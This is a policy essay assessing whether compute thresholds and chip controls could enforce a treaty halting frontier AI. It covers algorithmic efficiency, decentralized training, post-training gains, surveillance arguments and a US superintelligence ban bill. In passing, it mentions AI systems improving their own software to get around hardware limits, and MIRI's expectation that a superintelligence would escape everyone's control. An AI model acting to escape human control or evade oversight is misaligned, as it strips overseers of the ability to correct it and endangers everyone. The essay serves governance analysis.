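Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements used by the developers of two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out from the original papers how much computing each had taken to develop. About half would still have been possible if no project could have used more computing than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The result was about the same if no project could have had more than eight H100 chips. The experiments behind the transformer ran on a single machine with eight older chips, and a quarter of the improvements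 took almost no computing, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

If the surviving half had produced half of the progress, the yearly gain would have been about 1.7-fold (the square root of three) instead of threefold. In the example above, the dangerous model would then take 8.4 years to fall below the ban instead of 4.2, which is a useful delay but not a halt. The draft agreement would also let anyone have sixteen H100s, twice as many as in Barnett's calculation.

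Barnett's study draws on published papers, which leave out failed experiments and the later work of checking that an idea holds up in large models, so the true amount of computing was higher. Researchers with few chips would waste less, though. Barnett could not include unpublished methods from companies such as Anthropic, and he counted every improvement equally. He also found that the computing used in this kind of research was growing about 2.5 times a year, so a limit would restrict future work more than it would have restricted past work. Barnett is a co-author of the draft agreement, and his result supports its most controversial part, the limits on research.

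Other evidence suggests that scarcity would matter more. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help very little in small models and a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique saves 10% of the computing in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. People who could train only small models would gain less from such a technique and might never notice its value. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* as a result of spending on computing power, so when spending slows, algorithmic progress slows too. But their model excludes by assumption the case that would most worry a treaty's drafters, in which AI systems keep improving their own software on the chips they already have.

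Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If labor stays the same, cutting research computing by 90% would slow research to about 35% of its previous pace. The exponents are rough guesses, but under this formula too, chip restrictions would slow research considerably without stopping it.

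Better data also reduces the computation needed for training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. A treaty that restricted research on model designs but ignored the selection of training text would therefore miss the larger source of progress, at least in models of this size.

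### Training in many places at once

Chips are easy to detect when a developer needs a hundred thousand of them in one building. Kryś and colleagues describe two ways that is changing. In distributed training, one company coordinates several distant data centers. In decentralized training, volunteers or small firms contribute chips over the internet, and nobody may be in charge. Both depend on methods that let each group of chips work longer before exchanging results with the others, sometimes cutting communication by a factor of 500. A decentralized run might be very hard to shut down. But these methods don't reduce the number of chips a run needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect controls on chip sales to remain useful.

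Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest models. The computing used in decentralized runs was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that its organizers could gather enough chips this decade. Spreading the work is also inefficient, and going from one group of chips to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing.

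This is less reassuring than it seems, because the draft agreement would set its ban far below the frontier. The largest decentralized run in Epoch AI's survey used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half of the draft's limit. At its peak speed, Folding@home, a network of volunteers who lent their computers to medical research, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, or twenty times the limit. But such networks have recruited their members in public, and recruiting would be much harder for a project that had to hide from every government.

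Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also concludes that regulators would have to plan for developers who spread out their hardware to avoid registration. His remedies include chip tracking and limits on the memory in a cluster, as well as whistleblowers and forensic accounting, which don't depend on finding the chips.

### Improvements after training

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a gap that a limit on training can't close. People can get more out of a model after its developer has finished it. They can let it work longer on each problem, which sometimes brings a small model up to the level of a larger one. They can also connect it to tools or have several copies cooperate. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combines a language model with software for reading and testing code, and was the first system of its kind to find a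 previously unknown security flaw. People can also give a model specialized or secret data that its developer never had.

All of this takes chips, so inspectors in monitored facilities might see some of it. But the draft agreement lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues chose this because controls on everyday use would be much more invasive. They also write that such controls would become necessary if developers trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research, since it could find the more efficient methods that get around a limit on hardware.

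That condition may already hold. According to Tadepalli, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that AI accounted for 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli attributes more of the speed-up to additional chips and puts AI's share at under half. On either estimate, AI is contributing to the research that the draft would restrict, so the coalition would need to monitor some uses of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that their plan would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make it less so.

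### Does cheap AI make total surveillance unavoidable?

A more alarming argument starts from the same trend. If training becomes cheap enough, the argument goes, anyone with an ordinary computer could build a dangerous AI. Only constant surveillance of everybody could prevent that, so total surveillance is unavoidable. The last step is an only-solution argument that leaves out the premise that the danger will be prevented. Governments might refuse to watch everyone, or try and fail. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon was a response to the same kind of danger.

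A powerful gaming computer that sustains 100 trillion operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and training efficiency triples every year, that computer could, ignoring memory limits, train one in a year after about nine and a half years. Efficiency can't improve forever, but nobody knows where it stops. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 operations a second might be enough to do what a human brain does. At that rate, thirty years of a person's life come to roughly 10^24 operations, the level at which the draft's ban begins. This is a reason not to count on the minimum for training being high, though it doesn't prove that anyone could train an AI with so little computation, since evolution also shaped the brain.

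Scher and colleagues also write that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would be morally undesirable in any case. They conclude that governments should interrupt the trend, which removes the argument's first premise. If restrictions reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from a factor of 3 to 1.3, and home computers stopped getting faster, the gaming computer would take about forty years to become dangerous instead of nine and a half. Governments could also slow or stop the production of advanced chips, which depends on a handful of companies. Scher and colleagues don't propose this, but they say that if the world took its AI chips and chip factories out of use, a country that wanted to break the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

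The coalition would then have to watch a few people closely instead of everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research. They would verify compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers, and they compare this with existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research. The estimate assumes people do the work. If AI systems can do it, anyone who can run such a system has some of the necessary skill, and the number of people to watch goes up.

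Yudkowsky answers the charge of tyranny with a historical comparison. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people wrongly thought that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting nuclear weapons. He is using the failure of one only-solution argument to defend another, so the precedent should also make his readers more cautious about the claim that only a worldwide ban will work. The precedent supports him only in part, because the world survived the arrival of several new nuclear powers but, if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, would not survive a single violation of the ban.

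Scher and colleagues add that racing ahead creates a greater risk of tyranny than their proposed agreement does, since an aligned superintelligence could give one to ten people control over everyone. This is a fair warning to people who expect alignment to succeed, but it supports MIRI's own position less, because MIRI expects a superintelligence built soon to escape everyone's control.

Surveillance is therefore avoidable for as long as governments can hold back chips and research. The arrangement would still intrude on some people, and it might have to become stricter as methods leaked. It is much less certain that it could last for decades than that it could last for five years.

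### What would have to accompany chip control

The draft doesn't present control of chips as sufficient, and Barnett writes that limits on computing probably need legal measures alongside them. So the strong form of the second premise has little support even among people who want a halt. The weaker claim that governments couldn't enforce a halt without controlling chips is more plausible. Laws against research would be very hard to enforce if anyone could buy a hundred thousand chips without explanation.

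| What chip control misses | What could help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | Limits on some research, with interviews and whistleblowers | Harmful and useful research overlap |
| Training spread over many sites | Chip tracking and financial investigations | Governments and cloud companies have to share information |
| New uses of existing models | Rules for cloud companies and AI agents | Monitoring also affects ordinary users |
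| Fast progress inside a company | Outside evaluators with access to internal records | Companies control much of the evidence |
| A violation that succeeds | Secure software, protection against disease | It may not work against a superintelligence |

Regulators could also limit what models can do instead of the computing used to train them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a proposal that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made in November 2026. Companies would agree not to lower pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, below a set level until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Unlike a limit in FLOP, this limit wouldn't weaken as training methods became more efficient. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't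 reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Inspectors would also need access to a company's internal results, whereas they can find a large data center from its electricity use.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking three other things: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the AI agents inside a company, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its figures. These measures address the gaps in the FLOP thresholds fairly directly, although they would not reveal a project that nobody had reported.

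### The political position

The nearest thing to a national ban in the United States is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, amid "industry and government calls for a pause" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

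The bill defines superintelligence as any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because this definition is based on abilities, it still applies as training becomes more efficient. But its first part is closer to what most researchers call AGI, and a regulator could argue that it already covers some existing models. The agency would also have to judge a system's abilities, often after the developer had built it, whereas an inspector can count chips before training begins.

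A law in one country would leave other countries free to continue, so the bill makes it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls. Yudkowsky says that when supporters of an earlier proposal asked him about a national ban on new data centers, he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill Americans just as easily. He says they later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without comparable rules.

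Congress has not passed the Sanders and Casar bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department*, reported that it was unlikely to pass because the Republican majority had struggled to agree on even milder rules and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had asked for more government oversight, though not for this ban. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The American debate has since moved toward their position, but a treaty would need both governments, and neither has proposed one.
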